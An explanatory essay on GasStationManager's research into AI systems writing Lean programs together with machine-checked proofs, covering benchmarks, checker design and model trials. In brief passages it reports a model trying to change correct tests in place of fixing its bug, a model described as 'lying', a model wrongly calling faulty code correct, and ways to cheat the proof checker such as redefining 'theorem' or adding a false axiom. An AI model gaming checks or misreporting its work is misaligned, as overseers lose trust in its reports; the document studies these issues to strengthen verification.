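# Hard-mode verified coding: GasStationManager on AI that writes both the program and its proof

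## The task: a program and its proof from a formal specification

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program does what it is supposed to do. Engineers have mostly reserved it for software where a fault would be very expensive. *Clever* (2025), a paper on testing AI at this work, cites as successes the C compiler CompCert and seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Formal verification is rare in other software, largely because people have had to write the proofs themselves, which often takes more effort than writing the program.

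In hard-mode verified coding, an AI receives a formal specification, which is a precise logical statement of what a program's output must satisfy for every allowed input. The AI must return both a working program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

GasStationManager is a pseudonymous independent researcher who posts on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, and on the Zulip chat forum for the programming language Lean. In *Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*, a talk for the online Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, they argued that people should require coding AIs to provide machine-checkable proofs along with their code.

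### Lean, through one small function

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program, its specification and its proof can all be in one file. Its best-known users are mathematicians. Lean (2026), in a set of slides about the project, counts six Fields Medal winners among the people engaged with it, and quotes a 2025 award citation that calls Lean "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning".

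Suppose someone wants a function that returns the larger of two integers. In hard mode the task is a file with two holes in it:

```lean
def max2 (a b : Int) : Int := sorry

theorem max2_correct (a b : Int) :
    a ≤ max2 a b ∧ b ≤ max2 a b ∧
    (max2 a b = a ∨ max2 a b = b) := sorry
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the signature, which gives the function's name, its two integer inputs and its integer output. The theorem statement is the specification. For all integers a and b, the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. Without the last condition, a function that returned a² + b² would meet the specification, because for integers that sum is never smaller than a or b.

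The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing piece. Lean will compile a file that contains it, with a warning, but a theorem that rests on a `sorry` has not been fully proved. A solution fills both holes:

```lean
def max2 (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem max2_correct (a b : Int) :
    a ≤ max2 a b ∧ b ≤ max2 a b ∧
    (max2 a b = a ∨ max2 a b = b) := by
  unfold max2
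  split <;> omega
```

The line with the `if` is the implementation, and the last two lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces the name `max2` with its definition, `split` separates the cases where a ≤ b is true and where it is false, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple integer arithmetic, finishes both cases. These commands, called tactics, build a full proof in Lean's underlying logic. Lean then passes that proof to its kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. The kernel should reject a bad proof built by a faulty tactic, so it doesn't much matter who or what wrote the proof.

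If we swap the two outcomes, so that the body reads `if a ≤ b then a else b`, the new function compiles and has the right signature. It also gives the right answer whenever the two inputs are equal, so a test on 3 and 3 would pass. On 0 and 1, though, it returns 0, and the specification then requires that 1 ≤ 0. The theorem is now false, so no proof exists for an AI to find.

A programmer can also move the specification into the signature. Lean has dependent types, which are types that can mention values, so a function's return type can state what its result must satisfy:

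```lean
def max2 (a b : Int) :
    {m : Int // a ≤ m ∧ b ≤ m ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b)} :=
  if h : a ≤ b then ⟨b, by omega⟩ else ⟨a, by omega⟩
```

This version returns a number m together with a proof that m has the listed properties, and each branch of the `if` must supply both. The programmer has to prove the same things as before, but the proof is now part of the return value. In the Zulip discussion *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI*, GasStationManager (2024) called this a suitable style for language models.

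### Hard mode and its neighbours

Four settings are easy to confuse because all involve an AI and code that should be correct. They differ in what the AI starts with and what it must produce.

| Setting | What the AI receives | What the AI must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Code-only mode | A description in ordinary language and a signature | Code |
| Proving existing code | Finished code and a formal specification | A proof |
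| Hard mode | A formal specification and a signature, sometimes with a description | Code and a proof |
| Writing the specification as well | A description | A specification, code and proofs |

In *Hallucination Detection and Recovery*, GasStationManager defined code-only mode for a set of experiments in early 2025. For the function above, the AI would see only the sentence "return the larger of two integers" and the signature. Its code counts as correct if it passes test cases that the AI never sees. GasStationManager left out the proof to study coding mistakes separately from how well a model proves theorems.

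When the code already exists, the AI would receive the correct `if` line and the theorem, and would only have to write the two lines of proof. *miniCodeProps*, a 2024 benchmark, tests only this task, with 201 program specifications in Lean. VeriSoftBench, a 2026 benchmark, also tests proof writing for existing code.

At the other end, the AI starts from an English description and has to write the theorem statement too. Thakur's (2025) forum post *CLEVER* announces a benchmark of that name with 161 tasks, each in two phases. In the first phase, the AI writes a Lean specification from the description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the second, which on its own is hard mode, the AI writes an implementation and proves that it satisfies the verified specification.

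*Verina*, another Lean benchmark, is more modular. Each problem is a folder with a description, test data and a Lean file containing reference versions of the code, specification and proof. An evaluator can test an AI on the code, the specification or the proof alone, or on combinations of them, so hard mode is one of several tasks the benchmark supports.

Having an AI write the specification as well would save people a difficult job, but the AI could then correctly prove that its program meets the wrong specification. CLEVER guards against this by requiring a proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to a reference, but outside a benchmark there is usually no reference specification. In *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding*, a July 2025 forum thread about a demo app, GasStationManager (2025) wrote that humans should "own" the specification, or at least be closely involved in creating it and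 take responsibility for it. In the app, the user supplies the specification, an AI attempts the code and the proof, and a checker decides whether the result passes.

Hard mode in this sense is close to what *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) calls vericoding, the generation of formally verified code from formal specifications. Its tasks cover Lean, Dafny (a language designed for verification) and Verus (which verifies Rust programs). Like the `max2` example, each task in the paper's repository is a specification that compiles with some `sorry`, or the equivalent in the other languages, left in the code.

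Lean users also apply the term "hard mode" to competition mathematics, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) do in *Discover and Prove*. Many formal versions of competition problems include the answer in the theorem, so a system only has to prove it. Liu and colleagues call that easy mode. In their hard mode, a problem has two `sorry` placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof, and the system has to find the answer before it can prove anything. This closely parallels verified coding, except that a competition problem normally has one right answer, whereas many different programs can meet the same specification.

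### Two searches instead of one

In hard mode, the AI has to find both a function f and a proof that f(x) satisfies the specification for every allowed x. If the code were already written, the theorem would be fixed and the AI would only have to look for a proof. When the AI writes the function itself, each edit changes the statement it has to prove, so it has to search for an algorithm and a proof together.

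The two searches interfere with each other. A failed proof attempt may mean that the program is correct but the model isn't good enough at Lean and should keep trying, or that the program has a bug and further work on the proof is wasted. GasStationManager (2025) identified this ambiguity in a July progress report as the main difficulty in using failed proofs to find bugs. The same doubt can arise when proving existing code, but in hard mode the model has just written the code itself, so there is more reason to suspect a bug.

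The difficulty added by having to find an algorithm depends on the problem. Any current model can write a program that takes a maximum. Evidence from mathematics suggests that finding the answer is often easier than proving it. Liu and colleagues report that language models gave the right final answer to more than 80% of a set of problems on which formal provers succeeded less than 10% of the time. GasStationManager wrote in early 2025 that models' ability to prove code correct similarly lagged behind their ability to write correct code. So for familiar algorithms the proof is probably the bottleneck. Finding a program should matter more when the specification describes a result without hinting at how to compute it.

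Hard mode is also easier in one way than proving someone else's code correct, because the AI can choose a program that suits the proof.

One problem in GasStationManager's own small benchmark is to find, for a given natural number t, the least n such that n² ≥ t. One program counts up from 0 and stops at the first number that works. Its proof is fairly direct, because the program has already tried every smaller number and each one failed. Lean also requires a proof that the counting ends, which is easy because n = t always works. A second program could repeatedly halve an interval that contains the answer. It would be much faster on large inputs but would need a longer proof, including that larger numbers have larger squares and that the answer always stays in the interval. Both programs meet the specification, which doesn't limit running time, so a model that only has to satisfy the checker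 can submit the slow one.

Anyone who has to verify existing code cannot choose an implementation that is easier to prove correct. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post, points out that correct code can still be very hard to prove anything about. People who write code in a theorem prover often have to base implementation decisions on what the prover handles well. In the post's example, induction over a list is commonly easy for a prover in one direction and difficult in the other. A programmer who never meant to prove anything would have had no reason to care which direction the code took.

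The name "hard mode" can mislead, because writing a program and its proof is not clearly harder in general than verifying existing code. Hard mode requires more output, but the model can choose a program that is easier to prove correct. A high score in hard mode therefore wouldn't show that a model could verify a large body of code that people wrote years ago for speed.

### Code with Proofs: the Arena and its benchmark

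In November 2024 GasStationManager released two open-source projects for this task. One, Code with Proofs: the Arena, is a website where people post coding challenges with formal specifications in Lean and submit solutions, each with code and a proof. Lean's proof checker judges the submissions. GasStationManager wrote in *Progress Report #1* (2024) that the aim was to crowdsource and share data that could help train coding AIs. People on the Zulip forum soon contributed solutions and new challenges to the demo site.

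The site rejects any submission that still contains a `sorry`. A checker for hard mode also has to compare two files. *SafeVerify*, which GasStationManager built for this purpose, compares the submission with a target file that has `sorry` in the bodies the solver must fill. Every function and theorem in the target must reappear in the submission with the same name and type, so that a solver can't replace a hard theorem with an easy one.

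Ten of the Arena's challenges came from programming contests through autoformalization, the use of AI to translate a problem from ordinary language into a formal specification. GasStationManager (2024), in *Autoformalization of Coding Problems*, had Anthropic's model Sonnet translate 30 contest problems. Seventeen translations had no syntax errors. For ten of those, an automatic procedure proved that the specification agreed with the contest's test cases, and these ten went onto the site.

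One example challenge is `vote_result`. In its description, someone posts a comment that x people will vote up and y people will vote down, while another z people will vote in some unknown way. The program must return "+" if the upvotes are certain to win, "-" if the downvotes are, "0" if a tie is certain, and "?" if the result is open. The formal specification restates these conditions in logic. For "+", it requires that x + k > y + (z − k) for every k from 0 to z, where k is the number of unknown voters who vote up.

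That condition covers every way the unknown votes could fall, but a program doesn't have to check each one. It can return "+" when x > y + z, "-" when y > x + z, "0" when x = y and z = 0, and "?" otherwise. Deriving these comparisons from the specification is a small example of finding an algorithm.

The story helps a human solver by conveying at once what the program is for, and the original contest problem adds worked examples. A model may need the story less. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports that giving models descriptions in ordinary language along with the formal specifications did not significantly improve performance. If a description and a specification disagree, the program must satisfy the specification, because the checker does not use the description.

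The other project, Code with Proofs Benchmark, has 24 mostly easy problems. Most involve simple functions on numbers or simple recursion on natural numbers and lists. A typical problem consists of a description, a function signature and one or two theorem statements. The first problem is to find an integer x such that a + x = b, and its theorem is that the result satisfies this equation. Another is to find the smallest factor of a number greater than 1. It has two theorems, one that the result is a factor and one that no smaller factor above 1 exists. The last problem puts its whole specification into a dependent return type and has no separate theorem.

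A few of the problems hardly need an algorithm. In one, the solver must write a function that keeps only the list elements passing a test, and the theorem states that the output equals that of `List.filter`, Lean's built-in function for the same job. The solver can call `List.filter`, which makes the proof immediate. *A benchmark for vericoding* notes the same weakness in existing verification benchmarks, where a specification sometimes just repeats an implementation. CLEVER's designers tried to prevent this by writing every specification as a non-computable proposition, a logical statement that Lean can't run as a program, so that a model can't copy it as its solution.

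## The 2024 proposal and the case for this goal

GasStationManager posted the essay "A Proposal for Safe and Hallucination-free Coding AI" on 4 November 2024. In a LessWrong announcement, GasStationManager described it as a research agenda for open-source collaborators that would "eventually lead to coding AIs that have superhuman-level ability" and are safe and free of hallucinations.

In January 2025 GasStationManager summed up the essay as two claims. The first is that formally verified code is worth having for safety, because it comes with strong guarantees. The second is that feedback from a proof assistant such as Lean can help a model catch its own mistakes, which would make it a better programmer. Either claim could be true without the other. People could demand proofs from a mediocre coding AI, and a model could use Lean to debug its code and then deliver it without a proof.

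### Reading the specification instead of the code

GasStationManager motivated the safety claim in the abstract of the seminar talk by arguing that the easiest and most damaging attack for a superhuman AI hostile to humanity would be to persuade people to run "malicious code disguised as regular code". Lummis (2025), in *GSAI Seminar August 2025*, announced the talk for 7 August and then moved it to 11 September.

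Reading the code closely is a poor defence against an author much cleverer than the reader. The proposal has people read something else:

1. A person writes a formal specification, or at least reads and understands one, and it captures what they want from the program.
2. The AI returns a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker accepts the proof only if it is valid.
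4. So when the checker accepts, the program does what the person wanted on every allowed input, and the person can run it without trusting the AI or reading its code.

These steps are appealing because they don't depend on the AI's motives. A program with a valid proof meets the specification even if a hostile AI wrote it.

Much depends on the first step. Reading a specification saves effort only when the specification is simpler than the program. The specification for finding a number's smallest factor is two short statements, however elaborate the program gets. Reading the specification for `vote_result` saves no effort, because it has to describe every way the unknown votes could fall and is longer than the four comparisons that solve the problem.

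The specification also has to rule out everything the person would object to, because the AI chooses among whatever outputs it allows. Suppose someone asks for a function that takes a random seed and returns a large prime number for use in an encryption key, and the specification requires only that the output be prime and of a certain size. A program that ignores the seed and always returns the same prime, which an attacker already knows, would meet this specification, and its proof would be valid.

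The third step was less reliable than GasStationManager had expected. Within two weeks of the essay, Lean developers had pointed out ways to cheat the Arena website, and some submissions to the site used them. Lean lets users extend the language, so a submission could redefine the word `theorem` to mean something that needs no proof. It could also add an axiom that implies `False`, from which anything can be proved. GasStationManager admitted underestimating how much a robust checker mattered and began SafeVerify in response.

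The proposal also assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly. The proof covers the program as Lean's logic defines it, but the computer runs the compiler's output, and the compiler may have bugs. In January 2026 the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticized the proposal by name and raised several of these points.

### Feedback from Lean as a way to better code

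GasStationManager uses "hallucination" to mean code that is syntactically valid but gives wrong outputs, which is narrower than the usual sense of an AI making things up. A compiler catches syntax errors at once, so the interesting mistakes are in code that runs.

The essay describes two ways Lean could help with these. One applies while the model is solving a problem. Given a formal specification, a tool can use property-based testing, which runs the model's program on many generated inputs and checks each output against the specification. With the faulty `max2` that returns the smaller number, any two unequal inputs would expose the bug. Such a counterexample proves that the program is wrong, which a failed proof attempt can't do, and finding one doesn't require a full proof of correctness.

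Evidence that a program is wrong doesn't show which line the model should fix. In a recap of the method, GasStationManager (2025) called this a credit assignment problem, in which a bug is harder to find the further it is from the error signal. Dependent types shorten that distance by giving each branch of the program its own small statement to prove. A tool can test these statements separately before anyone tries to prove them. This resembles writing tests before code, except that the tests come from the specification and programmers don't have to think them up.

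The other mechanism works during training. A model would first learn from simple verified algorithms and their correctness proofs, then move on to harder ones. In July 2025 GasStationManager repeated the essay's view that continued improvement in coding AIs will eventually require reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, possibly in the style of Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches ahead from each position, and its neural network learns to predict which moves the search preferred and which player won. As the network improves, so does the search. In coding, a proof checker's verdict could take the place of the game's result.

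How the search should work for code was still an open question. One candidate was Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. GasStationManager lacked the budget and expertise for large-scale training, and so planned to find a good search method with existing models first and put it into a training loop later.

GasStationManager described the aim as recursive self-improvement, which is a slightly odd ambition for a safety project because success would help produce the superhuman coder described as a threat in the safety claim. The plan makes sense only if people keep demanding proofs once they have such a coder.

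### Would anyone ask for the proof?

In the January 2025 post, GasStationManager worried that if models kept lagging at proofs, people would be tempted to pick tools that skipped the proofs, because the makers of those tools would claim to solve more problems. There would then be little reason to build tools that supplied them.

GasStationManager responded by leading for a while with the second claim, that specifications and Lean's feedback make models better programmers. If so, developers who care only about ability have a reason to build the same tools that safety requires. By July 2025 GasStationManager was pitching the idea to Lean users as a version of "vibe coding" that would actually work. Vibe coding is the practice of having an AI write software from loose instructions without reading much of the result.

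The strategy is reasonable, but a company could use Lean to train or debug its models and still sell code without proofs, because the models improve whether or not customers receive proofs. Someone also has to supply a formal specification, and a person who wants software from loose instructions is probably not keen to write one.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, later argued similarly that when developers train models toward leaderboards that only run tests, they reinforce the ability to write code but not the ability to prove it correct. On the 189 problems of Verina, about 75% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote passed the tests, but the model could prove only 15% correct. It proved none of the others wrong, so most of the programs that passed the tests were neither proved nor disproved. The setup was fairly restrictive, with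 up to 50 proof attempts and short replies, and a looser one might have shown a smaller gap. Still, the lag that GasStationManager described in January 2025 clearly persisted in that generation of models.

### Who should own the specification

GasStationManager demanded that humans "own" the specification in a reply to a Zulip user who had brought up Clover, a project in which an AI generates code, specification and documentation together. GasStationManager broadly agreed with Clover's goals but differed on this point as someone "in large part motivated by AI Safety".

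The safety argument more or less forces this view, because the specification is the one thing in the whole procedure that a person reads.

People can own a specification without writing it themselves. In *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, GasStationManager (2026) proposed a library of machine-learning theorems in which human experts vet the formal statements and secure checkers check the proofs, which AIs may write. The experts would need to know only enough Lean to judge whether a statement faithfully translates the original theorem. In *Updates*, GasStationManager (2026) then announced VibeRegistry, a registry of AI-assisted Lean projects where experts can sign off on specifications. By then GasStationManager had stopped working independently and joined Axiom, a company that builds an AI prover.

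Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, reached much the same division of labour, in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. Miranda added that deciding what to ask may be the part people can't outsource. It is less clear how many people could do this for ordinary software. A customer ordering a payroll system often finds out what they wanted only after using it, whereas an expert on a theorem already knows what the theorem should state.

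### Objections from Lean users

The essay got a mixed reception on the Lean Zulip forum. Shreyas Srinivas, the most persistent critic in GasStationManager's thread, said the community already knew everything in it and several papers had already attempted it. GasStationManager agreed that the idea wasn't new, but said the obstacle was a lack of data. The essay's contribution, in his view, was to suggest that the open-source community create the data together. Srinivas replied that the essay then needed a proper literature survey, including older work on synthesizing programs from specifications without AI. That seems a fair criticism of the essay, but it doesn't affect whether either claim is true.

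Srinivas raised a more substantive objection, that the essay contradicted itself by wanting both useful programs and pure functions. Proofs are easiest for pure functions, which only take inputs and return a result. Useful programs also have side effects, such as reading files, sending messages and changing databases.

GasStationManager called this a fair point and gave what they described as a partial answer. Lean marks programs that have side effects with a special type, `IO`, which separates them from pure code. If a machine had verified all the pure parts and the `IO` parts were small enough to check by hand, they wrote, "then I might be prepared to trust the whole thing".

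A program that deletes old backups shows how this could work. A pure function takes the list of files with their dates and returns the ones to delete, and its specification requires that every file returned be more than 30 days old. A few lines of `IO` code then delete those files. A person can read those lines, and the proof covers the function, which contains the logic. A web server or a database does little besides interact with the outside world, so much more of its code would be left to human readers, and that is also the part where malicious code would do its damage.

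Opinions differed on how serious the scarcity of data was. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had the impression that people were thinking about generating synthetic training data, but he knew of no public work on it. He called it a "bonkers-sounding idea" of the kind that seems certain to fail and then works. Xiyu Zhai doubted that models needed a huge amount of data.

Srinivas also asked who would profit, since companies that train and sell models gain far more from a dataset than the people who make it, as artists had already found. Free access to the resulting models would not be enough, given what they cost to run, and Srinivas wanted at least guaranteed investment in theorem-proving research and mathematics. GasStationManager replied that contributors could choose a licence that forbids commercial use, or work for bounties. Srinivas pointed to Stack Overflow and GitHub as evidence that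 contributors cannot rely on the good faith of model owners. A licence does work only if model developers respect it or someone enforces it. Later that month, Vadim Fomin announced TheoremMarketplace, which pays bounties for proofs through a blockchain contract, and the two projects agreed to collaborate on a proof checker.

### FormalizeWithTest

GasStationManager's other solution to the shortage was to have a model generate the data. Programming contests have produced large collections of problems with descriptions and test cases but no formal specifications. A model can translate the descriptions into Lean, but someone then has to check the translations, and doing that by hand for thousands of problems would require the kind of manual work the model was meant to avoid.

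*FormalizeWithTest* uses the test cases for this. Its worked example is a function `add` that returns the sum of two integers. The model leaves the function's body as a `sorry` and puts the property that links inputs to output in a definition of its own:

```lean
def add_prop (a b out : Int) := a + b = out
```

A theorem, also left as a `sorry`, then states that whatever `add` returns has this property. Suppose the contest's test case has inputs 2 and 3 and output 5. The procedure substitutes these numbers and tries to prove `add_prop 2 3 5`, which means 2 + 3 = 5. It also tries to prove the negation. Nobody has to write `add` or prove the general theorem, and with concrete numbers the proofs are often easy enough for Lean's automatic tactics.

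If the procedure proves the negation, the specification conflicts with the test case and the translation is wrong. In the trial that supplied the Arena's ten contest problems, this happened with one of the 17 translations without syntax errors. Six more were unresolved because the tactics couldn't prove or disprove every test case. All the problems were easy, and each had only a few tests. In *Progress Report #2*, GasStationManager (2024) suggested using the pass and fail results to train better translators as well as to filter out bad translations.

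On Zulip, GasStationManager argued that this check suits code better than mathematics. A mistranslated theorem can happen to be true, but a coding problem asks for a function, and a wrong specification is "very unlikely to satisfy the test cases by accident". The argument holds for a specification that demands the wrong thing. If the model had written a − b = out, the test case would expose the error.

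The published procedure substitutes only correct outputs, so it cannot catch a specification that demands too little. If the model had written a + b ≤ out, every correct test case would pass, because the correct output equals a + b. The `max2` specification without its last condition would also pass, because correct outputs satisfy the remaining conditions. To catch these errors, the procedure would also have to try wrong outputs, such as 6 for 2 + 3, and confirm that the specification rejects them.

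Translation errors may not matter much in training data. In the same discussion, GasStationManager cited David Silver of Google DeepMind as saying that translations needn't be correct, since a prover can practise on any theorem statement. Thomas Zhu agreed for reinforcement learning, and understood that AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematical prover, had tried about 100 formal versions of each of a million problems. But Zhu thought correctness was crucial for benchmarks.

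It matters even more for someone who intends to run the program. In July 2025 GasStationManager planned to add the same translation method to the demo app, so a user could start from an ordinary description and a set of tests. A user who couldn't read the resulting Lean would have to rely on the tests, and a specification that was too weak could still pass them.

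## Trials with language models, December 2024 to July 2025

GasStationManager spent the months after the essay testing its second claim, that feedback from Lean helps a model write correct code. The trials were small, usually with one person guiding one model through one problem. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones used.

The first exercises, in December 2024, used Anthropic's Sonnet. GasStationManager showed it a proof that memoization (storing the answers to subproblems for reuse) is correct, and Sonnet adapted the proof to a new function after seeing a couple of Lean's error messages. It also did well at rod cutting, a standard exercise in dividing a rod into the most valuable pieces. Duve's *Verified Dynamic Programming with Σ-types in Lean* later credited GasStationManager with the general technique for memoization, which stores each answer with a proof that it is correct.

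### LeanTool's feedback loop

In the memoization exercise, GasStationManager had pasted Lean's error messages into the chat by hand. *LeanTool* automates this. The model sends a file to Lean, the tool returns any output and error messages, and the model revises the file and resends it. Models needed this feedback because Lean's syntax had changed quickly and they often got it wrong.

LeanTool also gives feedback on unfinished proofs. If the model sends a file containing a `sorry`, the tool returns the goal at that point, which is the statement still to be proved, and the facts available for proving it. For example, if a model writes the dependent-type version of `max2` and leaves a `sorry` in the branch that returns b, LeanTool returns the goal that a ≤ b, b ≤ b, and b equals either a or b, with a ≤ b as a known fact. The model can then work on that statement without changing the rest of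 the file.

Some proofs failed because the model couldn't name the result it needed from Lean's mathematics library. One lemma that GasStationManager tried in July 2025 states that 2ˣ ≥ x + 1 for every real number x ≥ 1. A model without a search engine identified that this follows from Bernoulli's inequality but couldn't name the library's version, and proving the lemma from scratch with calculus was too hard for it. Sonnet, with LeanTool and a search engine called LeanExplore, found the inequality and finished the proof fairly easily.

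### The voting problem

For an experiment on error recovery in January 2025, GasStationManager needed a problem that a model got wrong. Ten of the original 30 contest problems remained after translation into Lean. Three models (Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3) tried these ten in code-only mode, with LeanTool to help them fix syntax errors. GasStationManager dropped the problems on which every model still had syntax errors and those on which every model passed all the tests. This left one problem, `vote_result`, on which DeepSeek had failed one of four tests.

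In that problem, x people will vote up, y will vote down, and z more will vote in an unknown way. Let k be the number of those z people who vote up. The specification allows "0" only if every possible k gives a tie, and "?" if two values of k give different results.

DeepSeek's program compared the minimum and maximum possible votes on each side. With z unknown voters, there could be x to x + z upvotes and y to y + z downvotes. The program correctly returned "+" when the minimum upvotes exceeded the maximum downvotes, and "-" in the opposite case. It then returned "0" if the minimums were equal (x = y) and the maximums were equal (x + z = y + z). But the second equation follows from the first, so the condition amounts to x = y and ignores the unknown voters.

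The test that caught this had inputs 0, 0, 1, so both minimums are 0 and both maximums are 1. Neither side is certain to win, since 0 is not greater than 1. The program then checks its third condition, which holds because 0 = 0 and 1 = 1, and returns "0". The right answer is "?", because the one unknown voter decides the result. The specification also rules out "0", since with k = 0 it would require 0 = 1.

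GasStationManager wanted DeepSeek to find the mistake without seeing this test. Plausible, Lean's library for property-based testing, couldn't check the specification directly, apparently because of the statements about every k. So GasStationManager wrote a script that took random inputs from Plausible, ran DeepSeek's program on them, and passed each input and output to the proof routine from FormalizeWithTest. Out of 100 inputs, the routine proved the output correct for 83 and incorrect for 17. One of the 17 was the input 1, 1, 1, for which the program again returned "0".

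The script was somewhat lucky in its inputs. The program fails only when x = y and z is above 0, and Plausible mostly generated small numbers, so x and y were often equal. The contest allows values up to 100. If the script had drawn evenly from that range, x and y would have matched only about once in a hundred tries.

DeepSeek received the 17 failures, the specification and its own code, and changed the third condition to x = y and z = 0. The new program passed all four original tests. It makes the same four comparisons as the correct solution described earlier, so it is right for every input.

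GasStationManager also asked DeepSeek to review the faulty program against the specification, without giving it any counterexamples, and suggested trying some input values. DeepSeek replied that the program was correct. For the third case, it argued that if x = y, then x + k = y + (z − k), which is false when x, y and k are 0 and z is 1. It also wrote out the theorem, but put a `sorry` in place of the proof, with a comment that the proof was "left as an exercise".

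So the counterexamples enabled the repair, at least for this model on this problem. In a later run, GPT-4o made the same mistake and also repaired it after seeing failed tests. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got the logic right on its first attempt without a specification and had only syntax errors to fix. That suggests a better model could have avoided this bug without Lean's help.

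The experiment tested error recovery and required no proof of the final code. The routine proved facts about single inputs, and the four hidden tests determined whether the repair had worked. The experiment therefore provided evidence for the claim about better coding, but little evidence about hard mode.

### Alpha-beta pruning and its return type

The voting program is only a few lines long, so DeepSeek had few places to look for the bug once it had a counterexample. In March 2025 GasStationManager chose a longer task, alpha-beta pruning, a search method from classic chess programs. Models had learned the algorithm but tended to mix up two ways of writing it. In the first, one player maximizes the score and the other minimizes it. In the second, both maximize, and the program flips the sign of the score whenever the turn passes.

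The specification uses the second convention and starts from minimax, a simpler method that defines the right answer. A position is either a finished game, with a score between −100 and 100 for the player whose turn it is, or a list of the positions that player can move to. Minimax gives a finished game its score and gives a position with no moves −100. For any other position, it takes the value of each position in the list, flips its sign because the opponent moves next, and keeps the largest result.

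Minimax examines every position. Cafiero (2026) writes in *Alpha-beta pruning* that the amount of computation grows like bᵈ, where b is the number of moves available at each turn and d is how many turns ahead the program looks. Pruning reduces this computation. Suppose a player already has a move worth 5, and the opponent's first reply to a second move would leave the player with 3. The second move is then worth at most 3, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies.

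The function keeps track of two numbers, alpha and beta. If a position's value is alpha or less, the player has something at least as good elsewhere, and the exact value doesn't matter. If it is beta or more, the opponent can avoid the position, and again the exact value doesn't matter. GasStationManager put these cases into the return type, shown here in slightly tidied form:

```lean
inductive ABResult (g : GameTree) (alpha beta : Int) where
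  | value (x : Int) (h : x = minimax g)
  | ub (h : minimax g ≤ alpha)
  | lb (h : beta ≤ minimax g)
```

A result takes one of three forms. `value` contains a number and a proof that it is the exact minimax value, `ub` contains a proof that alpha is an upper bound on the value, and `lb` contains a proof that beta is a lower bound. As with the dependent-type version of `max2`, there is no separate correctness theorem to prove.

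The work starts with stubs, which are placeholders with the right type and deliberately wrong contents. GasStationManager's first stub for a position with moves always returned `ub`, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The goal left unproved is that alpha is at least the minimax value. The programmer copies this goal into the function as a check that prints an error if the goal is false on some input.

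For example, a position whose only move leads to a finished game with score 1 has a minimax value of −1. If alpha is −2, the check tests whether −2 ≥ −1 and prints an error, which identifies the faulty branch and an input that exposes it. The programmer then replaces the stub with better code, which may have stubs of its own, and runs the checks again on random game trees, and can leave the proofs until the checks stop failing.

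### From Sonnet 3.7 to a complete proof

Sonnet 3.7 was the first model to try the task, using Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It did not follow the gradual approach and wrote the whole function at once, with 12 checks. GasStationManager then had it compare the checks with the real proof goals from LeanTool. Two of the 12 turned out to be wrong, and Sonnet corrected them. The function then passed about ten random tests, as many as could run within Claude Code's two-minute limit.

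GasStationManager thought the code looked right and started writing the proofs by hand. This work showed that the specification should also require alpha to be less than beta. GasStationManager could then complete some proofs but not others, and realized that the program had a bug. In a longer run of 200 tests, only one caught it. At that rate, ten tests would miss the bug about 95% of the time.

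The failing input was a position with three moves. The first two were worth 1 each, and the third was worth 100 because it left the opponent with no moves. Sonnet's function returned 1 because it stopped when the second move was no better than the first, without evaluating the third. It had in effect swapped two cases, stopping after a poor move and continuing after one good enough to justify pruning.

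Sonnet couldn't repair the function, even when given the failed checks. It first tried to change the checks, and after GasStationManager explained that they were correct, it still found no sensible fix. The attempt took place in a new session a few days later, so lost context may have caused the failure.

GasStationManager next tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in another coding assistant, Goose, and pressed it to work in small steps. Gemini flipped the sign of the score when it moved on to the remaining moves in a list, although the turn had not passed to the opponent. It then caught and corrected the mistake, as GasStationManager had hoped it would. The finished function passed at least two runs of about 70 tests and a separate run of 200.

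Gemini made no progress on the proofs, so GasStationManager worked through them by hand and judged the code "essentially correct". That is a little generous by the standard of hard mode. In a few branches, Gemini's code returned alpha as an exact value when it had only shown that alpha was an upper bound. If alpha is 1 and the remaining move is worth −3, the type then requires a proof that 1 = −3. A game-playing program would still choose the right moves, because the caller only needs confirmation that the position is no better than alpha. But the function as written could not be fully proved, and the 200 tests had not revealed this.

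After this, GasStationManager proposed a revised workflow, Code-Test-Prove, which mixes proof attempts with coding and testing. A run with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 went less smoothly. GasStationManager later complained that o3's "lying" kept the model from benefiting from the tools, and remarked that the proofs from that run were less varied in style than those from the next.

That next run, reported in July 2025, used Sonnet 4 and the more expensive Opus 4 in Claude Code. Sonnet 4 used the tools well but needed to be told when to switch from coding to proving, which GasStationManager did at more or less random points. They later worked out a rule for when to switch. If a branch that is supposed to be finished fails its tests, it should be fixed at once. If only the stubs are failing, the next step is to try to prove the branch just completed.

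Sonnet 4 eventually got stuck on a proof, and GasStationManager switched to Opus 4. Opus also failed at one of the proofs, but it then sketched informal mathematical arguments for why the goal should be true. It kept trying to turn a sketch into Lean if the argument seemed sound, and otherwise looked for a fault in the program, which led it to a real bug. A failed proof can mean that the program is wrong or just that the prover couldn't find the proof, and GasStationManager had expected that telling which would require a much stronger Lean prover than any then available. Opus did it instead through good informal reasoning.

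Opus soon hit its usage limit, so Sonnet finished the work, with GasStationManager auto-approving its edits. The result was a complete implementation of alpha-beta pruning with every proof filled in. It still had the `IO` type, which earlier versions had needed to print failed checks. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because a function of that type can raise an error instead of returning a value, although this one never does so deliberately.

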